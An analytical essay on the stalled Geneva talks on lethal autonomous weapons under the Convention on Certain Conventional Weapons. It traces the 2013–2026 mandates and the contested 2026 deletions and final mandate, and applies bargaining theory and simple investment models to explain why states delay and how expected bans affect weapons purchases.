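# How stalled international talks change what states and companies do: the case of autonomous weapons

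## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Critics call these weapons "killer robots", while diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Since 2013 governments have met in Geneva to discuss what rules, if any, the weapons need. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The delegations have agreed on a list of principles, a description of the weapons and a set of elements that a future agreement might contain, but they have not agreed to start negotiating a treaty. The latest attempt to open negotiations failed on 21 November 2026.

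While the Geneva talks stalled, armies bought more autonomous systems, some governments wrote national rules, and AI companies made promises about military use and sometimes revised them. It is hard to establish whether the lack of progress caused any of this or only coincided with it. Answering that requires knowing what the delegations did, who objected to what, and on which grounds.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

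For most of the period, the delegations could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) sorts the rival definitions into a "standard" view and a "demanding" one. Its model for the standard view is the US Department of Defense's definition, which covers any weapon that can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A weapon still counts if a human supervisor can override it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch use much the same definition.

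That test is too broad, because it does not require artificial intelligence or even a computer. Armies have for decades used weapons that meet it, including missiles that home in on radar signals, missile-interception systems and arguably landmines. The demanding view avoids this problem by reserving the term for far more capable machines. British doctrine in 2017, for example, required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". The same document said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the UK chose the definition to make that statement true.

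A ban that used the demanding definition would forbid almost no weapons that anyone owns, while one that used the standard definition would cover air-defence systems that many armies regard as indispensable. This is one reason most serious proposals have two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

In September 2026 the CCW's expert group finally agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which covers systems that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and that can kill people in doing so. Lundgren and Wood think this is still far too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so a purely defensive interceptor would count as a lethal autonomous weapon. Their logic is probably right, but the breadth may have made agreement possible, since a reluctant state gives up very little by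 accepting a wide description that carries few duties.

### A framework treaty and a veto

Most of the CCW's rules about weapons are in its five protocols, separate agreements attached to the main treaty. Each covers one kind of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The most recent dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold works for the Lex International Fund, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, and his reports from Geneva are the most detailed public account of the 2026 negotiations.

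Any party to the Convention can propose a new protocol, and under Article 8 a majority of the parties (65 of 128) can then trigger a conference to negotiate it, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained in a briefing. The parties have not used this route for autonomous weapons. Instead, their annual meetings and five-yearly review conferences have issued mandates, which are written instructions on what an expert group must produce and by when.

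These meetings decide by consensus, which in Geneva means that a decision fails if any state taking part objects. Løvold calls this a de facto veto. A state can avoid a protocol's legal duties by declining to join it, but by objecting it stops those duties from existing for anyone and spares itself the embarrassment of standing outside a rule that most others have accepted.

Because decisions require consensus, delegations also spend days arguing over whether a group may "discuss", "formulate" or "negotiate", and whether it should produce a "measure", an "instrument" or a "protocol". In these talks, a "protocol" is legally binding, while an "instrument" could be a treaty or a voluntary code.

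### From discussion to a draft, 2013 to 2025

In 2013 the parties gave their chairperson a limited mandate to convene an informal meeting of experts to discuss questions about the technology. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The review conference of December 2016 then created a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the existing law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible because accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

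Russia and the United States, the two governments that would matter most in 2026, resisted even this modest work. The monitoring group Reaching Critical Will reported in *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* that both had objected at an earlier session to treating human control as a critical issue.

The 2021 review conference was the first real test of whether the talks would lead to negotiation, and they did not. The parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022) and gave it ten days of meetings for the following year. Stop Killer Robots said the result fell "shockingly short" of what was needed. The word "elaborate" came up again five years later.

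In November 2023 the parties gave the group a slightly more ambitious task, which was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase made agreement possible because states that wanted a treaty could read the elements as its first draft, while other states could read them as the outline of a guideline.

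From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, turned the mandate into a draft that delegations could edit, called the "rolling text". He revised it after each round of talks, during thirty days of formal meetings in three years. It had sections on what the weapons are, how the law of war applies, what human judgement and control require, how to reduce risks over a system's life, and who is accountable.

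Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate. By the end of the March 2026 session, after African states joined the call, there were more than 70, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at 76 on 4 September. Seventy of those were parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership. Automated Decision Research is the campaign's research arm, but it lists the states by name, so others can check the count. More importantly, all these governments had endorsed versions of the text that existed between May 2025 and the start of the final session, and that session produced a different version.

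### The September deletions

The group's mandate expired in 2026, so its last session, from 31 August to 4 September, had to finish the document. The decisive negotiations took place off camera and without civil society observers in the room. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post investigation that drew on documents and on three people familiar with the talks. According to the investigation, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the text on the final day. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, almost double the number that many other countries sent.

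They removed a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch noted that they also removed references to the weapons' design and development, and to explainability and traceability, the properties that let an investigator reconstruct why a system chose a target. The legal scope narrowed from international law in general to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, leaving out human rights law.

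Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded complaints from several participants in the January consultations that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the chair's latest draft. At least some of that language must have been restored by the summer, since the two delegations struck it out then.

Neither government answered the Post's questions, and much of the account relies on unnamed sources. But other delegations publicly confirmed its outline. Four days after the session, at a meeting to prepare the review conference, Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted "very important gaps", and Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central. These remarks come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High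 Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that garbles names, but its meaning is clear enough.

The report kept the characterisation, the requirement of human control and judgement for compliance with the law, and the restrictions on systems that cannot operate within the law of war. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", with some justification, because the group had never before agreed on substance in nearly this much detail. But the text that 76 states had called a sufficient basis for negotiation was gone, and its replacement left out several of the safeguards that would have gone beyond existing law.

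### What the states want, and why

That preparatory meeting, on 8 September, is also the best place to find governments giving their reasons in their own words.

Russia's delegate said that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or prohibitions. Russia also expects the weapons to reduce the harm that attacks cause. It accepts that human control matters for compliance with the law, but it wants each state to decide what form that control takes, which removes most of what the treaty's supporters hope to gain from the concept. Jurist reports that in an earlier working paper, Russia asked the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

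The United States prefers guidance to law. In September its delegate praised the characterisation and the paragraphs on human judgement, but argued that the group had run out of time on other questions, such as how particular rules of war apply to these systems and when a modified system needs a fresh legal review. The delegate proposed a multi-year mandate with more meetings, technical subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about states' own practice. This position is more demanding than Russia's because it accepts that someone must still work out how the existing rules apply. It would also mean several more years of talks with no commitment on the legal form. The United States already has a domestic policy, a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons.

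India's reasons have more to do with technology and security. Its ambassador said that the field is moving fast, that a framework must not impede legitimate research, and that delegations should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies. He added that states "inhabit different security realities". India wanted the group to keep deliberating and to become a place where governments compare how they apply the agreed principles at home.

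In a brief statement, China supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the Convention and hoped for a mandate acceptable to all. In November it went further and signalled openness to a new protocol, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). This second-hand account is thin evidence for such an important position, and openness to a protocol is little indication of which weapons China would let it cover.

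*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, names Israel, the United States and Russia among the big arms producers that oppose binding rules. Even so, Automated Decision Research counted Israel among the 26 most active delegations in the March session.

Governments that want a treaty argue that national rules will diverge without one. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the application of the law. Austria and Russia agree that each state now decides for itself what human control means, but disagree about whether this is a problem. The law of war tells commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. It does not specify how long an unsupervised drone may search, over what area, or for what kind of target. Russia is right that a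 treaty adds little if states would arrive at similar limits on their own. Otherwise, goodwill about general principles will not close the gap. As evidence of divergence, Austria could cite the delegations' recent failure to agree that such weapons must be predictable.

The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General side with Austria and renewed their joint call for a treaty in August. The ICRC asks for rules that preserve "meaningful human control", but states still disagree about exactly what that means.

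Many governments hold positions in between. France said that a negotiating mandate was possible but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus, while Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments. Britain, Japan and South Korea emphasised staying in the CCW, where the major military powers take part. South Africa agreed about the forum but still wanted a clear negotiating mandate, so a government can want a treaty without wanting to leave the CCW.

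### October: a large majority and a concrete proposal

By October, seven countries that supported negotiations (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, circulated a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end.

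Six days later the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that the equivalent resolution a year earlier had asked only for work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December, and no report of its vote had appeared by the start of that month.

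The vote did not oblige the CCW to do anything. The text used the more cautious "instrument" where Schialer's draft had "protocol", which probably helped it win 163 votes. But the vote showed how isolated the five open opponents were. India and China, whatever their reservations, were not among them.

### November: how "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November under a Swiss president, Ambassador Julien Thöni. Russia immediately objected to the agenda and to the presence of observers, including the European Union. The delegations got around this by meeting informally and therefore in private. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc 2026), drawing on Politico and NPR, reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. At midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument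 or were open to negotiating one.

A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal at the start of the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces what happened to its wording after that.

| When | The verb | The product |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, Schialer's proposal | negotiate | a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "negotiate", or else "consider and formulate" | a protocol, or else an "instrument or instruments" |
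| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | negotiate | a plain protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | negotiate, by consensus | an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | elaborate, by consensus | an instrument |

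Both the legal form and the content softened over these drafts. The form went from a protocol to something that might contain a few binding parts. On Thursday the delegations were already debating a sentence under which the document would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", which is close to the Russian and American position. The "framework protocol" of Friday afternoon puzzled nearly everyone, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Reuters also saw a draft that day and reported that further rules would come "progressively", with no immediate work on binding ones, which fits Løvold's description.

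By two o'clock on Saturday morning the treaty's supporters had given up on the protocol but still hoped to keep the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions. Russia reportedly refused both. Its head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, so he could not bargain. Ninety minutes later both had been dropped from the text, which the conference adopted at about 4:30.

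The supporters had the same veto and could also have refused the last draft. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they softened because they feared leaving with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had said on Friday that having no deal would be "terrible for the world". Without an agreement, the expert group would have had no mandate. Throughout the negotiation, Russia and the United States could have accepted that outcome more easily than Brazil could, though both had said in September that they wanted the talks to continue in the CCW.

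Accounts differ on how to divide the blame. Løvold's headline names both Russia and the United States, and the American preference for voluntary guidelines was public. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but credited the Americans with looking for a text that everyone could accept. All the objections that Løvold reports from the last hours came from Russia. But nobody outside the room knows whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock draft or was content to let Russia reject it. To some degree, other states let these two take the blame for opposition they shared. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

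### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

Under the final decision, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting by consensus an instrument on these weapons under international humanitarian law, and will report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. States postponed choosing between a protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is done, and the group will recommend one.

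The Swiss presidency and foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and said that the consensus rule had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach. There is some basis for calling it a step forward, because each mandate has required something more definite than the one before. In 2021 the group was to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument". Now it is to write the instrument itself and report back by a set date. Switzerland had also said in September that simply renewing the old mandate would not be enough, and the new one goes somewhat beyond that.

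The verb, though, is still "elaborate", as it was in 2021. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold argues, correctly, that Russia and the United States now each hold a veto over any later move towards binding rules in the CCW, although they held it before as well. Schialer's plan would also have ended in 2028, so on paper the supporters lost no time, but they lost the commitment that the final document would be a protocol. In 2028 any one of the 128 parties can object to the word "protocol" again.

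## What makes a negotiation stalled, and why states stay in it

A negotiation has stalled when the parties keep meeting but neither make the decision the meetings are meant to prepare nor get closer to it. If they stop meeting, the talks have broken down and everyone can see it. If they are still getting closer to the decision, the talks are only slow, although that can be hard for the participants to judge.

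Many long negotiations are slow rather than stalled. The UN conference on the law of the sea lasted from 1973 to 1982, partly because it covered everything from fishing limits to seabed mining, and it produced a convention. An open breakdown can also do less harm than it first seems to. The Uruguay Round of world trade talks collapsed in Brussels in December 1990 over farm subsidies, but the same governments concluded it three years later.

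The UN's portal on environmental treaties sets a stricter standard in its glossary entry, InforMEA's *Stalemate*, where talks must "make no progress and no possible solution is in sight". That would leave out the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and probably most stalls, because delegates who meet for years usually make progress on something. The following questions work better:

- Which decision is the process meant to prepare?
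- How often have the parties had the chance to take it and put it off?
- Has the work since then reduced the disagreement that held it up?

A change in position by the states that blocked the decision last time is a better sign of progress than the amount of text the delegates have produced, which is what people tend to look at.

### The test applied in Geneva

On autonomous weapons, the stalled decision is whether to negotiate a binding rule. The United States could argue that nothing has stalled, because governments asked the expert group to discuss the weapons and later to write elements of an instrument, and it did both. But the mandates the parties chose in 2021, 2023 and 2026 left open whether that instrument would be a treaty.

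The draft became much more developed over the same period. The characterisation agreed in September 2026 weakened an old excuse for delay, which was that nobody could say what the rules would cover. In October, seven countries proposed a negotiating mandate that listed no prohibitions of its own and would build on the elements the group had just agreed, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Support for negotiating on the draft also grew quickly.

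None of this changed the main objectors' positions, and the November drafts moved closer to their view. Under the consensus rule the decision depends on the least willing state, so new supporters brought agreement no closer. By this test the talks have stalled, even though the delegates got a lot done. Their work could still prove useful if Russia and the United States change their minds, since delegates could then finish a protocol much faster than they could have in 2016. But there is little sign that the talks are causing such a change.

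The Conference on Disarmament, a separate body of 65 states that also meets in Geneva, is more badly stalled. It produced the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and did most of the work on the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, but has produced no treaty since. Its members must agree by consensus on a programme of work before they can negotiate anything, and in most years they fail. In 2009 they agreed on a programme that included talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, but could not agree on how to carry it out, and they have no draft to develop in the meantime.

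The CCW came close to this in November 2026. In the week before the review conference, the CCW's annual meetings on mines and on explosive remnants of war ended without even adopting agendas (Løvold, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, 2026).

### Holding out for better terms

States may stay in unproductive talks because waiting can get them better terms. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides cooperation between states into two stages. First they bargain over which agreement to adopt, and then each has to resist the temptation to cheat on it. Earlier theorists had concentrated on the second stage, arguing that states which expect to deal with each other for a long time will keep their promises for fear of retaliation. Fearon accepted this but pointed out that a long future also raises the stakes of the bargaining.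 If the terms will hold for decades, it is worth losing a few years to get better ones.

His model has two states and two possible deals. Each state prefers a different deal, but both would take either one over no deal. Each waits for the other to give in, and waiting costs both of them something every year. Let x and y be the yearly value of the two deals to the first state, with x the larger, and let 1 − x and 1 − y be their value to the second. The yearly costs of having no deal are c₁ and c₂, and r is the rate at which the states discount the future. The prize for outlasting the other side is (x − y)/r, the yearly difference between the deals added up over all future years. In the equilibria where delay occurs, the expected wait is:

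(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

As r approaches zero, the states care almost as much about the distant future as about today, and the wait grows without limit because the prize gets larger and conceding next year becomes nearly as good as conceding now.

In Fearon's own numerical example, each year without a deal, each state loses five times the yearly difference between the two deals, and the discount rate is 10%. The expected wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63%. By the same formula, if the yearly loss falls to half the difference between the deals and nothing else changes, the expected wait is ten years. Both figures are for the slowest equilibrium, and the model has faster ones.

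The Geneva talks look more like the case in which delay does the negotiating states little harm. The people harmed by the lack of a rule are mostly those whom the weapons might hit, and they do not negotiate. A government that is building the weapons and expects to be good at it loses very little from another year without a treaty. Fearon also worked out a version of the model in which neither side knows how much the other loses from delay. In that version, the state that loses less holds out longer and tends to win, and by holding out it proves that it can wait.

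This argument needs caution because the model allows only two deals, while real negotiators can split the difference. Standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement when they can do so and each knows what the other wants. Fearon concedes that the theory gives no clear answer when they do not know. In November the delegates had many intermediate wordings available and tried several in two days, so they did not fail for lack of possible compromises. Fearon also could not measure how much leaders value the future, so he relied on broad comparisons. Central banks quickly agree on joint action to steady a currency, which will be over in weeks, while Russia and Japan have argued over the Kuril Islands for decades. This pattern fits his theory, but territory differs from exchange rates in many other ways.

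The argument also depends on states being able to enforce an agreement. If they all expect cheating, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and Fearon would expect them to talk about monitoring, sign vague commitments or not bargain at all. He finds some support for this in the Cold War. American and Soviet officials made little progress in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. They did better with the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could easily detect, and with the missile talks that followed the first spy satellites.

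Autonomous weapons are hard to monitor because whether a drone chooses its own target depends largely on its software, which satellites can't photograph and an army can change overnight. The theory would predict about as vague a mandate as "elaborate an instrument" in such a case. But the United States and Russia worked hard on the September deletions, and governments rarely go to that trouble over a text they expect everyone to ignore. The two governments may have worried less about cheating by rivals than about their own courts, allies and procurement officials, who might take the words seriously.

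Shifts in power make agreement harder. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* models two sides dividing a resource while their bargaining strength changes, and describes an experiment to test the model. In the model, a longer future makes the outcome less efficient, because the side gaining strength cannot credibly promise not to reopen the deal later. Military AI could easily produce such shifts. A state that expects to lead has a reason to wait, and its rivals can reasonably doubt that it will keep any agreement it signs today.

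### Talks that serve other purposes

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, pointed out in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) that governments also negotiate for what he called side effects. They can learn about a rival's intentions, mislead the rival, make propaganda, influence third countries or keep a channel of communication open. A government that negotiates for these reasons does not need an agreement and may prefer to do without one, whereas Fearon assumed that both sides want some agreement.

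The best-known side effect of negotiating is that it gains time. *Diplomatic Negotiation* cites Iklé on states that talk to prepare for a war, or to hold off an opponent until war no longer attracts it. It adds that a government can use talks to avoid any outcome, because while they continue it can say that the time is not ripe for a conclusion. The treaty's supporters see the Geneva talks in much this way.

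In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles backed "Open Skies", a proposal that the two superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air. According to the historical work that Fearon draws on, Dulles saw it mainly as a way to divert pressure from the public and allies while the United States pursued an arms race in which it was doing well. But he also expected a better deal later. That June he wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that America should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. He was both making propaganda and holding out for better terms, so evidence of one motive does not rule out the other.

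Attending the Geneva talks takes little effort. A government that attends hears how its rivals interpret the law, can point to the talks when its parliament asks what it is doing, and gets to edit a text that others will quote. Treaty supporters have also used the meetings to build a coalition that did not exist in 2013. These benefits plausibly keep everyone coming back, but no government has admitted to attending for them, and for most there is no document like the Dulles memo to settle the point.

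States also stay in talks to avoid being blamed for their collapse. In his history of the Kennedy Round, the trade talks of the 1960s, John W. Evans found that delay increased the political damage a country would suffer if it appeared to wreck them. Fearon uses this to explain why long talks sometimes end in a sudden deal. In the Kennedy Round, negotiators made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American president's negotiating authority from Congress ran out. In Geneva, fear of failure seems to have influenced the treaty's supporters, who gave way in November, more than the states that objected.

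In *Deadlocks in Multilateral Negotiations* (2010), the editor, Amrita Narlikar, complained that people ask how to restart talks before they ask why the talks stopped. Each contributor therefore checked a case against the same six explanations: a party has a better alternative to a deal, parties are bluffing, the balance of power is unfavourable, the institution's rules get in the way, parties think the terms are unfair, or domestic politics prevents concessions.

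The choice between these explanations matters because the remedies differ. A deadline may expose a bluff, but it won't sway a government that prefers having no deal. At least three of the six explanations fit the talks on autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States find current law an acceptable alternative to a deal, the consensus rule lets either of them insist on keeping it, and Russia's delegation said it had no instructions to accept negotiations. Talks on trade, climate and security also stalled in these years, and openDemocracy's *Gridlock* traces this to shared causes, largely economic and political shifts that the post-war order itself brought about. If that is right, a better chair or draft could have helped only slightly.

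### Stalling or disagreeing

A stalling state wants the delay itself, while a state that truly disagrees wants a different outcome and would accept it if the others offered it. The two often sound identical in the talks, so the evidence has to come from what they do. Useful evidence includes what a state does once the others have met its objection, whether it says which terms it would accept, whether it asks for time to finish a definite task, and whether it also blocks unrelated business.

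Russia's disagreement is real, because it opposes prohibitions as such. That alone does not easily explain its conduct on the last night. The two o'clock draft left the document's legal status open and required consensus, so agreeing to "negotiate" would have bound Russia to very little. But the draft also mentioned prohibitions, and one revision removed both that mention and "negotiate", so nobody can say whether Russia would have accepted "negotiate" by itself. The missing instructions prove little, since a government that wants to stall can decline to send any. Løvold heard delegates describe this as a two-level game, in which negotiators use limits set at home as leverage abroad.

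Russia also blocked unrelated business. It refused to approve agendas unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and it wanted any single state to be able to have the whole segment stopped. Its target was the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. This shows Russia is willing to halt the CCW, though apparently over a different dispute. In any case, a government that wants no new rule behaves the same way whether it is stalling or disagreeing, because delay gives it what it wants.

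The distinction between stalling and real disagreement matters more for the United States, because it says it wants an outcome. Its September proposal for technical work on open legal questions and its objection to Russia's conditions on observers are consistent with that, and both suggest a real disagreement about the form of a rule. But it is asking for more practical detail just after its diplomats helped delete some, and five more years is a long time to spend on optional guidelines. The drafting in 2027 and 2028 should make its motives clearer. If the group answers the American questions and the United States then raises new ones, stalling will be the better explanation. If the United States instead accepts a detailed text and objects only to making it binding, its disagreement about the form of a rule was real.

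The treaty's supporters deserve the same scrutiny, since they have not used their nominal majority to call a negotiating conference. Most of them did not back the faster plan in November either. Løvold counted only a dozen states behind its one-year deadline. Some of the rest may sincerely think that a treaty without the major powers is worth little. Others may support a treaty simply because the position is popular and requires nothing of them as long as Russia is sure to object.

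### The case for consensus

The best argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the states that have the weapons in the talks. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel can safely take part in the CCW because nobody there can outvote them. A treaty that they boycott would mostly restrain governments that have few such weapons. Consensus also makes the results harder to disown. The United States and Russia both accepted what the September text says about human control, so neither can easily dismiss it as the opinion of small states. Since the law of war already binds them, an agreed reading of it may influence their conduct without a new treaty.

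Consensus has also produced binding rules. The parties to the CCW banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them on any scale, and the Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, also by consensus. In both cases the major powers wanted some ban and argued about its terms. When a major power wants no ban, the other states get an agreed description of existing law and further meetings, which have some value but are much less than the treaty's supporters wanted.

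Fearon points out that when many states bargain, one that holds out usually risks the rest making a deal without it. In the talks that led to the Single European Act of 1986, France and Germany could credibly threaten to form a free trade area between themselves when Britain held things up. Under the consensus rule, nobody can make that threat inside the CCW as it now operates. But Fearon expects the threat to work mainly on states that the others can do without, and a treaty on autonomous weapons can hardly do without the United States and Russia. Losing the threat is therefore a weaker objection to the consensus rule than it first seems.

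Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement", and that this gives disproportionate leverage to anyone who withholds agreement. Many other international bodies settle disputes over procedure by majority vote. The CCW could do that for agendas and speaking slots and keep consensus for rules about weapons. No military power would then risk being outvoted on its arsenal, and the November conference would not have spent its opening arguing about when the European Union may speak. But the parties also adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so any one of them could block the change.

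## How an expected rule changes decisions made today

A ministry that orders a weapon today may rely on it for decades, so it has to guess what the law will allow before any treaty exists. An AI company that signs a contract with an army has to make a similar guess. Anticipation means acting now on a belief about a possible future rule, including the belief that it will never come. Talks can therefore change purchases and promises without producing a treaty, by changing people's guesses about how the talks will end.

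Economists have studied this mostly in the cases of factories, forests and pollution. Their reasoning applies fairly easily to weapons, but the prediction depends heavily on what a treaty would do to the weapons armies already own.

### Buying a weapon that a treaty may ban

Suppose a weapon costs K and gives its owner a military benefit worth V a year. The buyer discounts future benefits at a yearly rate r. A ban that would make the weapon useless arrives with a yearly hazard h, which is roughly the chance that it comes in the next twelve months if it has not come already. Each future year's benefit then shrinks at the rate r because it is distant, and at the rate h because the ban may have come first. Adding up all the years gives V/(r + h), so buying pays if:

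V/(r + h) > K

Suppose, for illustration, that V = 20, K = 100 and r = 0.05. Buying is then worthwhile if h is below 0.15, which means an average wait for the ban of more than 6.7 years. If the ministry thinks a ban is about four years away (h = 0.25), the weapon is worth only 67 and the ministry should wait. If a failed conference leads the ministry to expect a ban in about twenty years instead (h = 0.05), the weapon is worth 200 and the ministry should buy, even though neither the law nor the military situation has changed.

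The hazard that matters is the chance that a treaty will bind this particular buyer. Russia can keep itself out of any treaty, so its own h is close to zero whatever happens in Geneva. Much the same is true of the United States under its present policy. A stall should therefore have the most effect on governments that would have joined a treaty, and the least on those that caused the stall, which would have bought the weapons anyway. (Outsiders do sometimes feel a treaty's effects, for example when allies refuse to host a weapon or suppliers stop making it.)

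Urgent need also weakens the effect of an expected ban. If a war raises V from 20 to 60, the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.55, and the ministry buys unless it expects a ban within about two years. Purchases of cheap weapons that armies use up quickly are even less sensitive. A drone that costs 10, lasts a year and yields benefits of 20 a year is worth buying unless the ministry expects a ban within about eight months. The prospect of a treaty therefore matters much more when deciding whether to build a drone factory or a large uncrewed ship than when deciding whether to buy the next batch of drones.

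The formula also assumes that a ban would destroy the weapon's whole value. The owner could often change the software so that an operator has to approve each attack. If the weapon kept half its benefit in that mode, it would be worth at least 200 at any value of h, and the ministry in the example would always buy.

### When a treaty would spare existing stocks

Some treaties are more lenient about weapons that states already have. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. When the CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines in 1996, they let states put off some of the technical requirements for up to nine years.

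If the ban exempts weapons that a government bought before it took effect, the weapon in the example is worth V/r, or 400, regardless of h. The ministry then only has to decide when to buy. Suppose the weapon costs 100 today and will cost 60 next year. Buying now gives a net value of 300, while waiting a year gives 340, or about 323 after discounting, so the ministry waits if it expects no ban. At h = 0.15, there is about a 14% chance that a ban will prevent the purchase during that year. This cuts the expected value of waiting to about 278, so the ministry buys immediately. Buying now becomes the better choice once h exceeds about 0.075.

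Exempting existing stocks reverses the earlier prediction, because buyers rush when talks seem close to success and slow down when talks stall. A long transition period can have a similar effect. Nine years of use at 20 a year are worth about 145 today, so a ban that allowed nine more years of use would not deter anyone from buying at 100, even if they expected the ban next month.

Campaigners who want a treaty to slow purchases before it takes effect should care as much about its transition clauses as about its chances of adoption. The CCW's existing protocols mostly restrict how armies may use a weapon, so they would normally also cover weapons a state owned before it joined. If states expect similar rules for autonomous weapons, they seem more likely to delay purchases than to rush them. But negotiators could easily exempt existing weapons to secure an agreement, and buyers who expect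 this may buy early.

American landowners provide the best measured example of a rush to act before a rule applies. Under the US Endangered Species Act, owners may not damage the habitat of an endangered animal living on their land, but they may do so while the animal lives only next door. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so an owner who cuts the trees early never attracts one. Hosting a single colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, followed more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. Owners near many woodpeckers cut their trees about three years younger than owners near few. For a 50-year-old stand, the estimated chance of harvest was 44% with no woodpeckers nearby and 51% in the areas with the most.

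That is a modest average effect, and Lueck and Michael think it probably reflects large changes by a few owners. They estimate that the extra cutting removed habitat for 25 to 76 colonies, in a state whose main population had 371. They could not tell whether the law saved more habitat than this on land where the birds already lived. They also cite a faster rush from 1999, when North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. According to a newspaper story headlined "Landowners Saw Opportunity in Government's Delay", landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much within a few months as they normally did in a year.

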